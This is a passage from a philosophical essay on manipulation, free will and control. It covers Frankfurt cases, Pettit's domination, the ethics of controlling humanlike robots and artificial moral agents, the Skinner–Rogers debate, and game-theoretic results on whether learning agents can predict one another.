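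Pereboom answers that being undecided should include being open to new considerations. Someone who is unsure about Case 4 can learn from Case 1, where the answer is clearer. McKenna accepts that Case 1 counts for something, but he thinks real lives provide evidence on the other side. He describes Ann, who as a child watched a parent slowly die during an early and brutal form of chemotherapy. The experience taught her that life is short and she shouldn't waste it. She never chose this influence, but she regards it as a source of her autonomy. Most people would consider her free and responsible, and Pereboom admits that this counts against his position.

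Fischer (2011), in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, also reverses the order of the cases. He first imagines that Ernie's parents, John and Mary, conceive him by accident. He then supposes that they want a baby, and finally that they intend their baby to perform a particular act thirty years later. Fischer can't see how any of these changes could affect Ernie's responsibility, and he thinks that replacing the parents with Diana makes no difference either. He calls the result a stalemate. Readers who start with Diana tend to doubt that anyone in a deterministic world is responsible, while those who start with John and Mary tend to think that Ernie is.

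The stalemate over determinism leaves open whether a controller can deprive an agent of a kind of autonomy that Ann still has because nobody arranged her childhood to shape her values.

### The controller's intention and the agent's history

*On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) compares two explanations of why manipulation seems to excuse an agent. Either the change in the agent's values bypassed the agent's own capacity to assess them (the "bypassing" view), or the agent became subject to someone else's will (the "manipulator-focused" view).

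They begin with another of Mele's cases. Sally is one of the gentlest people on Earth. While she sleeps, psychologists erase her values and replace them with those of a killer. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George, finds that this fits her new values, and kills him. In a variation, a freak electromagnetic storm makes the same changes to another woman, Natalie. Many people would excuse both women. A bypassing view explains this easily, but a manipulator-focused view can't excuse Natalie, because nobody manipulated her. In Ernie's case, Diana did her work before he had any capacities to bypass, so only a manipulator-focused view can explain why he might be less responsible than an identical man with an ordinary origin.

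Accidents are another problem for views based on the manipulator's intention. Suppose the psychologists wanted Sally to bake her neighbour a pie but turned her into a murderer by mistake. She seems no more responsible than if they had intended the murder. Robyn Repko Waller proposed that people deserve less blame for an action if someone else intended it and intervened to bring it about. As De Marco and Cyr point out, this would also apply to a man who eats a chocolate bar because a friend suggested it. He may deserve slightly less blame, as the proposal implies, but it can't explain why Ernie seems to deserve much less.

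Gideon Yaffe's account is closer to the engineering idea of control. He compares two people who grow up confined in dark rooms and become completely docile. A captor deliberately conditioned one, and the other suffered the same treatment by misfortune. The captor uses what engineers call feedback, and would push the first person back on course if that person began to think independently. Nothing would push the second person back, so Yaffe concludes that the captor's victim has fewer possible lives available.

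De Marco and Cyr object that Sally would still seem unfree if her manipulators died immediately after operating on her. They also object that if someone stands ready to intervene but never needs to, the agent acts alone and seems responsible for what she does. Yaffe could answer the second objection, but not the first, by requiring that the manipulator actually intervene at some point.

These objections count against using feedback to explain every case of manipulation, but a person can lose autonomy in more than one way. Natalie's new values aren't the result of her own judgement, yet if she later questions them, nothing will stop her from changing them. Someone whose captor corrects every departure from a set of values can't change them, even if the person originally chose those values freely. So an agent's causal history affects whether its values are its own, and a controller's readiness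 to intervene affects whether the agent can revise them. The controller's intention matters mainly because it makes the corrections consistent.

### How people judge manipulated agents

In *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, Murray and Lombrozo (2017) tested how people judge such cases. They recruited 480 American participants online for each of seven experiments and gave each person one short story. In one story, a tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee as part of a plan to kill Cedric. The drug makes the businessman desperately want to kill someone, and he deliberately knocks over a table, killing Cedric. In another version, a pigeon accidentally drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman, who would rather kill someone than be scalded, does the same.

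Participants rated the businessman's moral responsibility, free will, blame and causal role from 1 to 7. Across all the stories, the average rating was 3.52 for killers manipulated by another person and 5.74 for killers whose actions had a non-human cause.

Later experiments separated the manipulator's intention from the method. In the last experiment, the manipulator always intended the death. The killer's average rating was 5.42 when the manipulator caused the death by changing the killer's surroundings, and 3.63 when the manipulator bypassed the killer's mind. For free will alone, the averages were 5.23 and 2.78.

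The manipulators' intention made less difference than their method. In the sixth experiment, the killers' average rating was 4.87 when the manipulators intended the death and 5.44 when they only foresaw it. This 0.57 gap is about a third of the gap between the two methods. Killers whose manipulators intended the death and changed only the surroundings were rated 4.87 in the sixth experiment and 5.42 in the seventh, a difference almost as large as the 0.57 gap.

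By this standard, most people would probably think that a controller who moves prizes between doors leaves the player fairly free, but one who drugs the player does not. The ratings don't show who is right about Plum. They also concern single acts, so they don't show how people would judge someone whom a controller had steered for years. Murray and Lombrozo also describe a study by Adam Feltz, who asked people about Pereboom's four cases and got significantly different ratings for each. Pereboom therefore can't claim that these people already agreed with him, though he can say that they overlooked how similar the cases are.

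### A master who never interferes

Everyone who takes control in these stories does something to the agent. The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person can be unfree even if nobody does anything to them. His example is a slave whose kindly master never gives an order and lets the slave travel, work and marry as the slave likes. But the master could start giving orders at any time, and no law or person would prevent it. Pettit says the slave is unfree because the slave does these things only with the master's permission. He calls this domination.

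If Pettit is right, perfect control makes an agent unfree even when the controller doesn't use it. Dennett defines control as an ability, so a controller that could send the player through either door has control even while it lets the player choose. If nothing checks this ability, the player is in the same position as the slave.

Pettit's claim is about freedom as a relation between people, and it isn't obvious that the slave also lacks autonomy. The slave may have well-considered values and act on them every day. Such a slave would be self-governing under accounts that define autonomy only by the agent's psychology. Domination directly threatens autonomy only if governing oneself also requires that nobody else have the final say.

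Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that a person's freedom depends on which actions, and which combinations of actions, other people are likely to prevent. Slavery usually makes people very unfree because masters usually interfere and slaves have to behave in ways that keep their masters from interfering. A slave who can go to market only after flattering the master isn't free to go without flattering anyone. But Carter and Kramer hold that if a master is so kind that there is almost no chance of interference, the master's power takes away almost none of the slave's freedom. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could subdue a whole community but hates the idea and lives quietly in the hills. He thinks it would be strange to say that the giant makes everyone unfree.

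Pettit answers by drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's claim that a prisoner can't become free just by losing the wish to leave. Pettit argues that a slave can't become free just by charming the master, either. If freedom depended only on the probability of interference, the slave could become free through flattery, even though the master would have as much power as before. Pettit adds that the master's power changes the slave's options, because the slave can go to market only if the master is willing.

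On Carter and Kramer's account, a slave who has to flatter his master isn't fully free, because he can't act without flattering him. This doesn't apply if the master is kind by nature and needs no flattery. In that case they really disagree with Pettit, because they measure freedom by what the slave can do, while Pettit also considers who decides whether the slave can do it.

The practical difference is smaller than it seems, because even a small yearly chance of interference adds up. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that the master will turn cruel or die and leave the slave to a cruel heir, the chance of this happening within fifty years is about 40 percent. A law that stopped masters from interfering would protect the slave throughout that time. Carter and Kramer can therefore also favour checks on power, because they make interference less likely. Pettit would want the checks even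 if everyone knew that the master would never change.

### Control over artificial agents

In *A new control problem*, Nyholm (2022) applies the ethics of controlling people to robots. He distinguishes several aspects of control, including whether a thing does what someone wants, how well that person understands and monitors it, and whether they can change or stop it. Someone has complete control if they have all of these fully, in as wide a range of circumstances as possible. Nyholm argues that self-control can be good in itself, but that complete control over another adult is bad in itself. If a robot were a person, complete control over it would be wrong for the same reason.

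Nyholm doubts that robots will become persons. He is mainly concerned about robots that look and act like people, because complete control over such a robot would symbolise one person's control over another. He compares this with violence against humanlike robots, which may be objectionable because it glamorises violence against people, even if the robots feel nothing. But giving up control of a powerful robot could be dangerous. Nyholm calls this conflict a control dilemma, and suggests that designers avoid making humanlike robots unless they have a very strong reason. If people make such robots, they could control them in a way that acknowledges how wrong it would be to treat a human being like that.

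This objection is to what the control represents, so it applies whether or not the robot has any autonomy to lose. It would apply to a lifelike mannequin with a simple motor but not to a much more sophisticated agent in a plain metal box.

The philosopher Daniela Vacek objects, first, that nobody wants, or should want, complete control. Even a jealous partner who wants to decide what someone wears and whom they meet doesn't want to decide how often they blink. People want considerable control, which is extensive and reliable enough for the situation. Second, Vacek argues that considerable control over people is often acceptable and even desirable. Parents have it over their children, and the head of a research project has it over the project's members. If control over a person can be acceptable, control over something that only resembles a person is wrong only if it has some further feature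 that makes it wrong.

Vacek's examples show that Nyholm can't condemn all control over humanlike robots just because it resembles control over people. But the control in each example is limited, so the examples don't show that complete control would be acceptable. As Vacek says, an employer may check an employee's work but shouldn't interfere with the employee's religion. Pettit's idea of domination helps to explain the difference between limited and complete control. Other people can restrain an employer's power over an employee who can complain, appeal or resign, but a slave has no such protection. A robot that could do none of these things would be more like the slave, though this would matter for the robot's own sake only if it had interests.

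Arvan (2022), in *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, considers machines that might have such interests. Arvan describes three ways to build an artificial agent that follows moral rules, and sees serious risks in all of them:

- An "Inhuman" agent applies moral rules without understanding them as people do. It is likely to behave inhumanely, with possibly catastrophic results.
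- A "Better-Human" agent understands morality somewhat as people do, but its designers have corrected for some human errors. Reducing some errors may make others worse.
- A "Human-Like" agent has a moral psychology like a person's. It would probably repeat human moral failures, and it might well be conscious and have a will of its own, which would entitle it to rights and freedoms similar to those of people.

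Arvan and Nyholm both use the phrase "new control problem", but for different problems. Arvan's is how to ensure that people and Human-Like agents have a morally appropriate amount of control over each other. Solving it would require at least what David Hume and John Rawls called the circumstances of justice, which include a rough equality of power, so that no party can dominate the rest. Arvan expects people and such machines to differ vastly in ability, and therefore thinks justice between them would be far harder to achieve than justice among people. If Pettit is right, good intentions on the stronger side wouldn't be enough, because the weaker side would still depend on them.

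## The view that a controlled agent can still act freely

Pettit's kindly master has complete power over the slave and never uses it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, also imagined a controller who never has to act, but he used the example to attack the principle of alternate possibilities. This principle, which almost nobody had questioned, holds that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. If the principle is true, a controller that leaves an agent only one possible action also removes the agent's responsibility for that action.

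Frankfurt begins with a case in which Jones has decided to do something for his own reasons, and someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. Jones does it. If he panics, forgets his decision and acts out of fear, the threat explains his action and excuses him. But if he acts on his original reasons, Frankfurt thinks he is as responsible as if nobody had threatened him, even though the threat alone would have been enough to move him. On this view, a threat excuses people when it is why they acted, not just because it left them no reasonable alternative.

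A critic could answer that Jones had an alternative, because he could have defied the threat and accepted the penalty. Frankfurt therefore describes a controller whom Jones can't defy.

### Black and Jones

Black wants Jones to make a particular decision but would rather not reveal this. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Jones is going to decide otherwise, Black will make him decide as Black wishes, perhaps with a potion or by manipulating his brain. But Jones makes the decision Black wanted for his own reasons, so Black does nothing.

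The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) quotes a version by John Martin Fischer in which Black is a neurosurgeon who has secretly put a device in Jones's brain. If Jones shows an inclination to vote for the Democrat, the device makes him decide to vote for the Republican. If he decides on his own to vote for the Republican, the device only monitors him.

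Jones votes Republican either way, so Black has complete control over the outcome. But if Black and the device had never existed, Jones would have deliberated the same way and cast the same vote for the same reasons. Frankfurt argues that a fact can't excuse an action if it plays no part in explaining it. He proposes a weaker principle that people are not responsible for an action if they did it only because they couldn't have done otherwise.

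Some defenders of the original principle reply that Jones did have an alternative. He could have failed to decide on his own to vote Republican, and Black would then have made him do it. Fischer calls such small alternatives "flickers of freedom" and doubts that they matter. If Jones had taken this one, Black would have controlled his vote, and it is hard to see how that possibility could make Jones responsible for a vote he cast by himself.

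Others appeal to general abilities. Someone stranded in the wilderness without a car still knows how to drive. Jones likewise keeps his general ability to vote for the Democrat, because the device hasn't changed how he thinks. If responsibility requires only this ability, the case doesn't refute the principle. Neil Levy, whose argument Cova discusses in *Frankfurt-style cases User Manual*, instead holds that an intervener's mere presence can remove abilities that responsibility depends on. Levy has to explain how an idle device could do this without affecting anything that happens in Jones's head.

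Maria Alvarez, in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the 'Principle of Alternate Possibilities'*, denies that anything could cause a person to perform an unavoidable action, because an unavoidable event wouldn't count as that person's action. On this view, the device could guarantee a mark on the ballot paper but not that Jones votes. Black would therefore control the result of the action but not the action itself, though he may not care about the difference if he only wants the Republican to win.

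### How Black knows when to step in

Black has to intervene before Jones decides, so he needs a sign of what Jones is about to do. Frankfurt suggests a facial twitch. In the past, Jones's face has always twitched when he was about to choose one option and never when he was about to choose the other. The philosophers Robert Kane and David Widerker argue that any such sign creates a dilemma:

- Suppose the sign settles what Jones will choose. Then something before the choice determined it, and people who think determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. Frankfurt can't persuade them with a case that assumes he is.
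- Suppose the sign doesn't settle the choice. Then Jones can show the sign for the Republican, so that Black relaxes, and still vote for the Democrat. He has a real alternative, so the case doesn't show that people can be responsible without one.

Cain (2014) reports general agreement that this is the most pressing difficulty for cases that rely on a prior sign.

The dilemma also shows that control held in reserve can depend on prediction. Unlike a thermostat, which can wait until the room is slightly too cold, Black has to act before Jones makes the wrong decision. Suppose Black's sign is right 95 percent of the time, and Jones, if left alone, would go against Black's wishes in 20 of 100 decisions. On average, Black misses one of these 20 and steps in on 4 of the other 80, when Jones would have done what Black wanted anyway. If Black intervenes at the slightest doubt, he will miss fewer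 decisions but take over more of those that Jones would have made as Black wished. More accurate forecasts would let Black keep control while leaving Jones to make more decisions on his own.

For the case in which the sign settles the choice, Fischer argues that even if earlier causes determined Jones's vote and he therefore isn't responsible, the idle device that removed his alternatives can't be what excuses him. In *Responsibility and Control* (1982), Fischer adds that incompatibilists can accept Frankfurt's conclusion about alternatives without accepting that determinism is no threat to responsibility. Deterministic causes, if they exist, produce each step of Jones's deliberation, whereas Black's device does nothing.

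The main reply to the other half of the dilemma is to find a sign that doesn't determine the choice but still lets the device prevent the alternative. In Derk Pereboom's example, Joe is considering an illegal tax deduction. He can decide against it only if a strong moral reason occurs to him, and even then he may cheat. Nothing determines whether such a reason will occur. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that will make Joe cheat if it detects one. None occurs, so Joe decides to cheat and the device stays idle. A moral reason could have occurred to him at any time up to the moment he decided, so its absence didn't determine his choice. He seems responsible for cheating, even though he couldn't have decided to be honest.

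Pereboom's neuroscientist can control Joe's decision without predicting it, by watching for Joe to think of the moral reason, which he must do before he can decide to be honest. The device would therefore sometimes intervene unnecessarily, when Joe would have thought of the reason and cheated anyway. The neuroscientist also has to know that nothing else could lead Joe to be honest, because the device would not intervene if fear of an audit changed his mind. A critic can add that if Joe was able to bring a moral reason to mind deliberately, he had an alternative of a sort, though using it would only have triggered the device. Lockie (2014), in *Three Recent Frankfurt Cases*, rejects two of Pereboom's tax cases and a Frankfurt case constructed by Widerker.

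In Alfred Mele and David Robb's version, Black needs no sign because he doesn't have to forecast Jones's decision. He starts a process in Jones's brain that will produce a Republican vote at a certain moment unless Jones decides on that vote by himself at the same moment. But the process can guarantee the vote only by blocking every other decision, and critics doubt that this differs from determining the choice.

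### Acting from one's own reasons

In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, Fischer and Ravizza (2012) explain responsibility in cases like Jones's by guidance control, which an agent has when an action comes from the agent's own reasons-responsive mechanism. Regulative control, by contrast, requires alternatives. In one of their examples, a learner steers a car to the right. The instructor has a second set of controls and would have turned the car right if the learner had tried to go anywhere else. The learner therefore has guidance control of the car without regulative control, because the learner couldn't have made it go elsewhere.

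A mechanism here is the process that produces a choice, such as ordinary deliberation. The mechanism is the agent's own if the agent has come to see themselves as the source of what it does. To test whether it responds to reasons, we keep the process the same and imagine different reasons. The process must let the agent recognise reasons in a regular, understandable way, and in at least some cases lead the agent to act on a good reason for doing otherwise. Jones's deliberation meets this test. If he had learned that the Republican took bribes, the same deliberation, without interference, could have led him to vote for the Democrat. Black would have interfered, but he is not part of the process that actually produced the vote.

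Suppose a controller wants the player to go left and truthfully tells them that the left-hand prize is 2 points larger. The player compares the prizes and goes left. If the right-hand prize had been 20 points larger, the player would have made the same comparison and gone right. If the controller instead stimulates the player's brain to produce a decision to go left, the player would still go left even if the right-hand prize were 20 or 2,000 points larger. Both methods produce the same choice, but the player has guidance control only when persuaded.

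The test also applies to a controller that keeps adding to the right-hand prize until the player prefers it. The player responds to the prizes actually on offer, and so has guidance control over each choice. But the player lacks regulative control, because the controller cancels any preference for the left.

However, guidance control doesn't distinguish offers from threats. Someone who hands a wallet to an armed mugger is responding to an excellent reason, and might well refuse if the mugger threatened only a pinch. If we don't blame the victim, it is because handing over the wallet was sensible, not because the victim's reasoning had stopped working. The test doesn't exclude lies either, since a player the controller has misled about the prizes still reasons about them. In manipulation cases like Professor Plum's, the victim also responds to reasons, so Fischer and Ravizza have to rely on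 the requirement that the mechanism be the agent's own.

### Skinner and Rogers on designed surroundings

Most real controllers can't manipulate people's brains directly, but they can change people's surroundings. On 4 September 1956, at a meeting in Chicago, two American psychologists debated whether people controlled this way can still be free. They were B. F. Skinner, a behaviourist, who explained behaviour by its observable causes, and Carl Rogers, a psychotherapist. *Science* published their exchange that November as *Some Issues Concerning the Control of Human Behavior*. Dooley points out in *Kuhn and Psychology* that both men assumed psychologists could use their knowledge to control people. They disagreed about whether psychologists should, and about whether anyone's choices are free.

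Skinner held that everyone controls other people and is controlled by them. People condemn coercion and compulsion but accept inducement and persuasion. In his view, all four are techniques of control that differ only in how effective or conspicuous they are, and people tolerate the gentler ones because these preserve an illusion of choice. He also complained, in a passage quoted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record* (2021), that people may refuse to control others even where it would help, for fear of criticism. He wanted scientists to help design better social practices, and he expected despotic rule to be among the first practices to disappear.

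Rogers replied that scientists can find the means to a goal, but someone has to choose the goal first. Engineers can work out how to build a bridge after people have decided they want one. A science of behaviour therefore can't establish by itself that people ought to be controlled. Rogers also said that, in his experience of therapy, clients became submissive and rigid when therapists manipulated them, and more open and creative when therapists refused to control them. He took this as evidence that personal choice is real. Skinner answered that when a therapist gives up control, it passes to other forces in the client's world, never to an inner self.

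Skinner's answer treats every cause of behaviour as a form of control. Dennett's distinction between causing and controlling implies that a client's childhood or the local weather can influence the client without controlling them, because neither has a goal for the client. Skinner's answer is stronger when the other forces include a domineering husband or an advertiser, since a therapist who steps back may then leave the client to a worse controller. His claim about the four techniques also overlooks a difference central to the concept of guidance control, which is that persuasion works through a person's judgement of reasons while some forms of compulsion bypass it.

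Yet Rogers was closer to Skinner than the debate suggests. In *Implications of Recent Advances in Prediction and Control of Behavior*, Rogers lists many conditions that he thinks have predictable effects on people. For example, clients become more confident and self-directing if their therapist is genuine, accepting and understanding. He believes brainwashers use many of the same principles in reverse, though he admits no objective research has verified this. Educators could therefore use psychology to produce either "passive followers or independent citizens".

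A therapist or teacher who deliberately creates such conditions is also designing people's surroundings, but if the design works, those people become harder to steer. Rogers describes an experiment by Richard Crutchfield in which a majority opinion strongly influenced about a third of a group's responses, even when that opinion was clearly false. Some participants gave way on almost every item and others on hardly any. Those who resisted were confident and not defensive, and Rogers thought they resembled people from democratic homes and students of accepting teachers. A designer who raised such people would have shaped their general character but have little power to dictate their opinions afterwards.

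Control over surroundings could plausibly leave people free in this way, but Rogers's evidence for it is weak. Independent participants resembled people from democratic homes, but this doesn't prove that such homes make people independent, and Rogers calls his generalisation speculative. Skinner's wider claims were also poorly supported. In a review reproduced on chomsky.info (1971), the linguist Noam Chomsky separates Skinner's experiments on conditioning from his speculations about human behaviour. The experiments can be sound without supporting the claim that choice is an illusion.

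### Choosing within limits

Surroundings can also restrict where people can go without shaping what they want. In an example from lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, you are talking happily with a friend when someone locks the door without your noticing. You stay freely, although you are not free to leave. John Locke used a similar example in the seventeenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Locke's prisoner can't avoid staying in the room, but he can avoid deciding to stay, because he could protest or try the door.

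The lock controls where the prisoner is but not what he decides. It works without any sign of what he is about to decide, so the dilemma about Black's sign doesn't arise. Black needs a sign because he wants to control the decision itself but intervene only if he has to.

A controller that locks the right-hand door only to prevent three rights in a row does something similar. It responds to choices the player has already made and does not determine which of the 504 permitted ten-round sequences occurs. If the player chooses by tossing a fair coin, the lock never interferes in 504 of 1,024 games, or about 49 percent. If the controller instead enforced one particular sequence, the player would produce it without interference in only one of 1,024 games.

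Control over a range therefore leaves far more room for an agent to act unaided than control over every act. But the number of permitted sequences doesn't measure how much freedom the agent has. The 504 permitted sequences are of little use to a player who only cares about going right three times in a row.

### Responsibility for an act and standing towards a controller

Frankfurt and Pettit both describe someone who has power over another person but doesn't use it. Frankfurt concludes that this unused power makes no difference to Jones's responsibility, while Pettit concludes that it makes the slave unfree. Both conclusions can be true because responsibility for an act depends on what produced it, while domination depends on what a power-holder could do and whether anything would stop them. A slave who breaks a promise to a friend can deserve blame, even though the master could have forbidden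 the friendship.

Changing the details of Frankfurt's case can alter either conclusion without altering the other. Frankfurt says that natural forces could take Black's place. Suppose Jones has a rare disease, instead of a device in his brain, that would have forced him to vote Republican if he had been inclined to do anything else. He votes Republican for his own reasons, and Frankfurt would hold him just as responsible as before. But Jones is no longer dominated in Pettit's sense, because domination is a relation between people and no one now has power over him.

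Now suppose that Black is there after all, and that Jones leans towards the Democrat. The device makes him vote Republican, so he isn't responsible for the vote. He is no more in Black's power than he was when the device did nothing, because Black could always have used it and nothing would have stopped him. Whether Jones is to blame depends on why he voted as he did, but he remains in Black's power until someone removes the device or puts it under a check that Black can't override, even if Jones would never have given Black a reason to use it.

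## Whether learning agents can predict each other

Black can control Jones's decisions because Jones doesn't know that his face twitches before he decides. If Jones found out, he could fake the twitch, and Black would have to find another sign, which Jones might also learn to fake. Black and Jones would then each be trying to predict the other.

Game theorists study this problem with a game called matching pennies. Two players each turn a penny to heads or tails at the same moment. The matcher wins if the pennies match, and the evader wins if they differ. A controller who has to guess which door a player will choose is in the matcher's position if the player wants the guess to be wrong.

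The evader can protect itself by tossing a fair coin. If the matcher plays heads with probability q, it wins with probability q × ½ + (1 − q) × ½, which is ½ for any q. More computing power or a longer record of past tosses doesn't help the matcher, as long as it can't foresee the toss. But if the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the matcher can win 60 percent of the rounds by always playing heads.

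In matching pennies, when both players toss fair coins, neither can do better by changing only their own strategy. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, but players who have to learn about each other may never reach it.

### Learning to predict and playing well

A player can start with a list of strategies the opponent might be using, give each one a probability, and update the probabilities by Bayes' rule after every round. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who do this, and who always play a best response to their beliefs, learn to predict each other if their starting beliefs contain a "grain of truth". Each player must give some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is using. The players learn the right probabilities for each other's moves, which is less than perfect prediction.

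Nachbar (1997) showed in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* that this condition is hard to meet. In many repeated games, if players have suitably even-handed beliefs and play as well as they can, each will choose a strategy that the other had ruled out.

In an example from Nachbar's 1996 draft, each player believes that the other always plays heads, always plays tails or tosses a fair coin every round. A player with these beliefs can learn to predict any of the three strategies. But a learning player should use what it learns, and none of the three does that. One best strategy for the matcher is to play either side in the first round and then stick with whatever the evader played in that round. The evader can likewise stick with the opposite of the matcher's first move. Neither of these strategies is among the three that the other player considers possible.

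Suppose both play heads in the first round. The matcher wins and stays with heads, but the evader switches to tails for good and wins every later round. The matcher has now seen one head followed only by tails, and the fair coin is the only strategy on its list that could produce this. The chance of a fair coin landing tails twenty times in a row is about one in a million, but the matcher has no other explanation. Heads is as good as tails against a fair coin, so the matcher has no reason to switch. In the other three openings, too, whoever loses the first round wins all the rest.

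A longer list would let the matcher notice the run of tails. But the best response to a longer list is also more complicated, and Nachbar proved that this response still falls outside the list. A player also can't prepare for every possible strategy, because every prediction rule has some opponent, like the player in Putnam's proof, who makes it wrong by at least half in every round.

The theorem covers two-player games, repeated forever, in which neither player has an option that is always at least as good as the others. The players must be impatient enough, although in matching pennies any degree of patience will do. Their lists must also be "neutral". Among other things, the lists must not depend on the payoffs, must treat the players alike, and must include trivial variations on any strategy they contain. Nachbar claims only that caution and open-mindedness can't guarantee successful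 prediction, not that failure is certain or even likely. Players who do learn to predict each other may therefore have started with beliefs that already suited their opponent.

### When players don't know each other's payoffs

Nachbar's players know each other's payoffs and learn by Bayes' rule. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) allows any learning rule but makes the payoffs private. In its example, two people play matching pennies for snacks. If both show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone; if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. If the pennies differ, A buys B a coke or a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes these snacks.

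A perfectly rational player chooses randomly between heads and tails only if both are worth exactly the same to it. If B expects A to play heads with probability 0.127, for example, B is indifferent only if its preferences satisfy one exact equation. B's forecast can depend only on its starting beliefs and the moves so far, so B could hold only finitely many forecasts at this point, each with its own equation. B's preferences could take any value in a continuous range, so the probability that they satisfy any of these equations is zero.

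Both players therefore choose heads or tails with certainty in every round. If both also predicted well, each would know what the other would do, and one of them would want to switch. So at least one of them must be predicting badly. This argument assumes that the players care only about the current round, but Foster and Young prove that when players plan ahead, with probability one, at least one of them never learns to predict the other. According to the abstract of the published version, forecasts differ substantially from the true probabilities in "a positive fraction" of rounds.

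The theorem applies to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to randomise among all their options. Each player's payoffs are then changed by small random amounts, drawn once before play begins. The theorem assumes that the players learn only from the moves they see, so it doesn't cover a controller who can read the other player's payoffs or code.

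Perfect rationality is the most doubtful assumption. A perfectly rational player who values heads a hundredth of a point more than tails has to play heads every time. If the player were willing to give up that hundredth, they could toss a coin instead, and the opponent could learn the odds.

Foster and Young add that an outside observer may find regularities even when the players can't predict each other. In a learning rule called fictitious play, each player assumes the other is tossing a coin with a fixed bias, estimates the bias from past moves and plays the best response. Suppose the matcher starts as if it had already seen 1.5 heads and 2 tails, and the evader as if it had seen 2 heads and 1.5 tails. The matcher then plays tails three times, then heads seven times, then tails eleven times. An observer who always guessed that the matcher would repeat its last move would be right in 18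 of the 20 rounds after the first. Yet in the long run each player comes to believe the other is tossing a fair coin. A controller watching from outside the game may therefore be able to predict such players.

### Forecasts that stay calibrated

A forecaster can guarantee a weaker property, called calibration, against any opponent. A forecaster is calibrated if, over the long run, events it gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time, and likewise for every other forecast it uses. A forecaster that follows a deterministic rule can't guarantee this, because an opponent who knows the rule can defeat it. But Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster that picks its forecasts partly at random can be calibrated on any sequence of events. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* notes that this holds even when the forecaster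 is predicting an opponent.

Suppose, for example, that the player has gone right more than 40 percent of the time after forecasts of 40 percent, and less than 50 percent of the time after forecasts of 50 percent. The forecaster picks one of these two forecasts at random. If the player goes right, this improves the record for 50 percent and worsens the record for 40 percent, and going left does the reverse. Since the player doesn't know which forecast was picked, it can't reliably choose the move that worsens that forecast's record. The forecaster can always find either a forecast with a good enough record or a neighbouring pair like this one, because a forecast of 0 can't be too high and a forecast of 100 can't be too low.

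The method depends on the forecaster keeping its random draws secret. In the standard set-up, which Gupta and Ramdas (2022) describe in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, the opponent sees everything else the forecaster does. Gupta and Ramdas also prove that the error in general shrinks only with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds.

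A forecaster can be calibrated without helping a controller predict which door the player will choose next. Suppose the player alternates between left and right. A forecaster who always gives "right" a 50 percent chance is calibrated but useless to the controller. Another forecaster gives "right" a 10 percent chance before every left and a 90 percent chance before every right. This forecaster isn't calibrated, because the player never goes right after a 10 percent forecast, but a controller who acted on these forecasts would pick the correct door every time.

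If both players in matching pennies respond to calibrated forecasts of each other, neither gains a lasting advantage. Foster and Vohra proved in another paper that when players respond this way, the long-run pattern of play approaches correlated equilibria, which are patterns where no player who knows their own part would gain by departing from it while the others keep to theirs. The only correlated equilibrium in matching pennies gives each player half the wins.

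### Predictors that can model each other

Kalai and Lehrer's result would be much more useful if players could draw on a large set of strategies that included the best responses to beliefs about that same set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) first describes a small set of this kind for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Every strategy in the set cooperates until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the set. This stops being true if the set also includes tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move.

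Their large set uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that programs can query about what other programs will do, including programs that also query the oracle. Each query is about whether a given program will output 1 with a probability above p. The oracle's answer must be correct if the probability is above or below p, but may be random if the probability is exactly p.

This lets the oracle handle a contrary program, which asks the oracle whether its own output is more likely to be 1 or 0 and then outputs the opposite of the answer. Any definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle instead gives each answer half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability one-half, so neither answer breaks the rule. The oracle avoids the paradox of the box with two lights because it no longer predicts which light will come on.

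Programs with access to such an oracle can carry out every computable strategy, as well as the best responses to beliefs about all the strategies in the set. A Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than whatever it is predicting, but agents with this oracle can predict each other even when they are equally powerful. No ordinary program can reproduce the oracle's answers exactly. It can only approximate them with answers that eventually become accurate, and nobody can tell when they have become accurate.

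Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found that the 2016 paper, which two of them co-wrote, had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, they gave a corrected solution and proved that Bayesian players with these beliefs come close to a Nash equilibrium if they play the same game repeatedly and know what it is.

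Players who don't know the game can get stuck in a poor strategy. In an example from Leike and colleagues, the matcher repeats heads, heads, tails forever while the evader always plays heads, so the matcher wins two-thirds of the rounds. Either player could win every round by responding to the other's pattern, but neither tries, because each starts out strongly believing that if it changed its own pattern, it would probably lose all future rewards. Players can escape this trap with Thompson sampling, which makes them try alternatives. They pick a hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs and act for a while as if it were true. This result doesn't contradict Foster and Young's theorem, because that theorem is about players who always choose what looks best.

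*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends this work to agents that predict their own actions as well as everything else. Their predictor averages over all programs that can consult that same predictor, giving simpler programs more weight. The paper proves that a consistent predictor of this kind exists, so agents that use it can predict each other without an endless regress of "I predict that you predict". Such agents also treat their own choices as evidence about similar agents. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, an agent expects the copy to make the same choice it does, so it cooperates.

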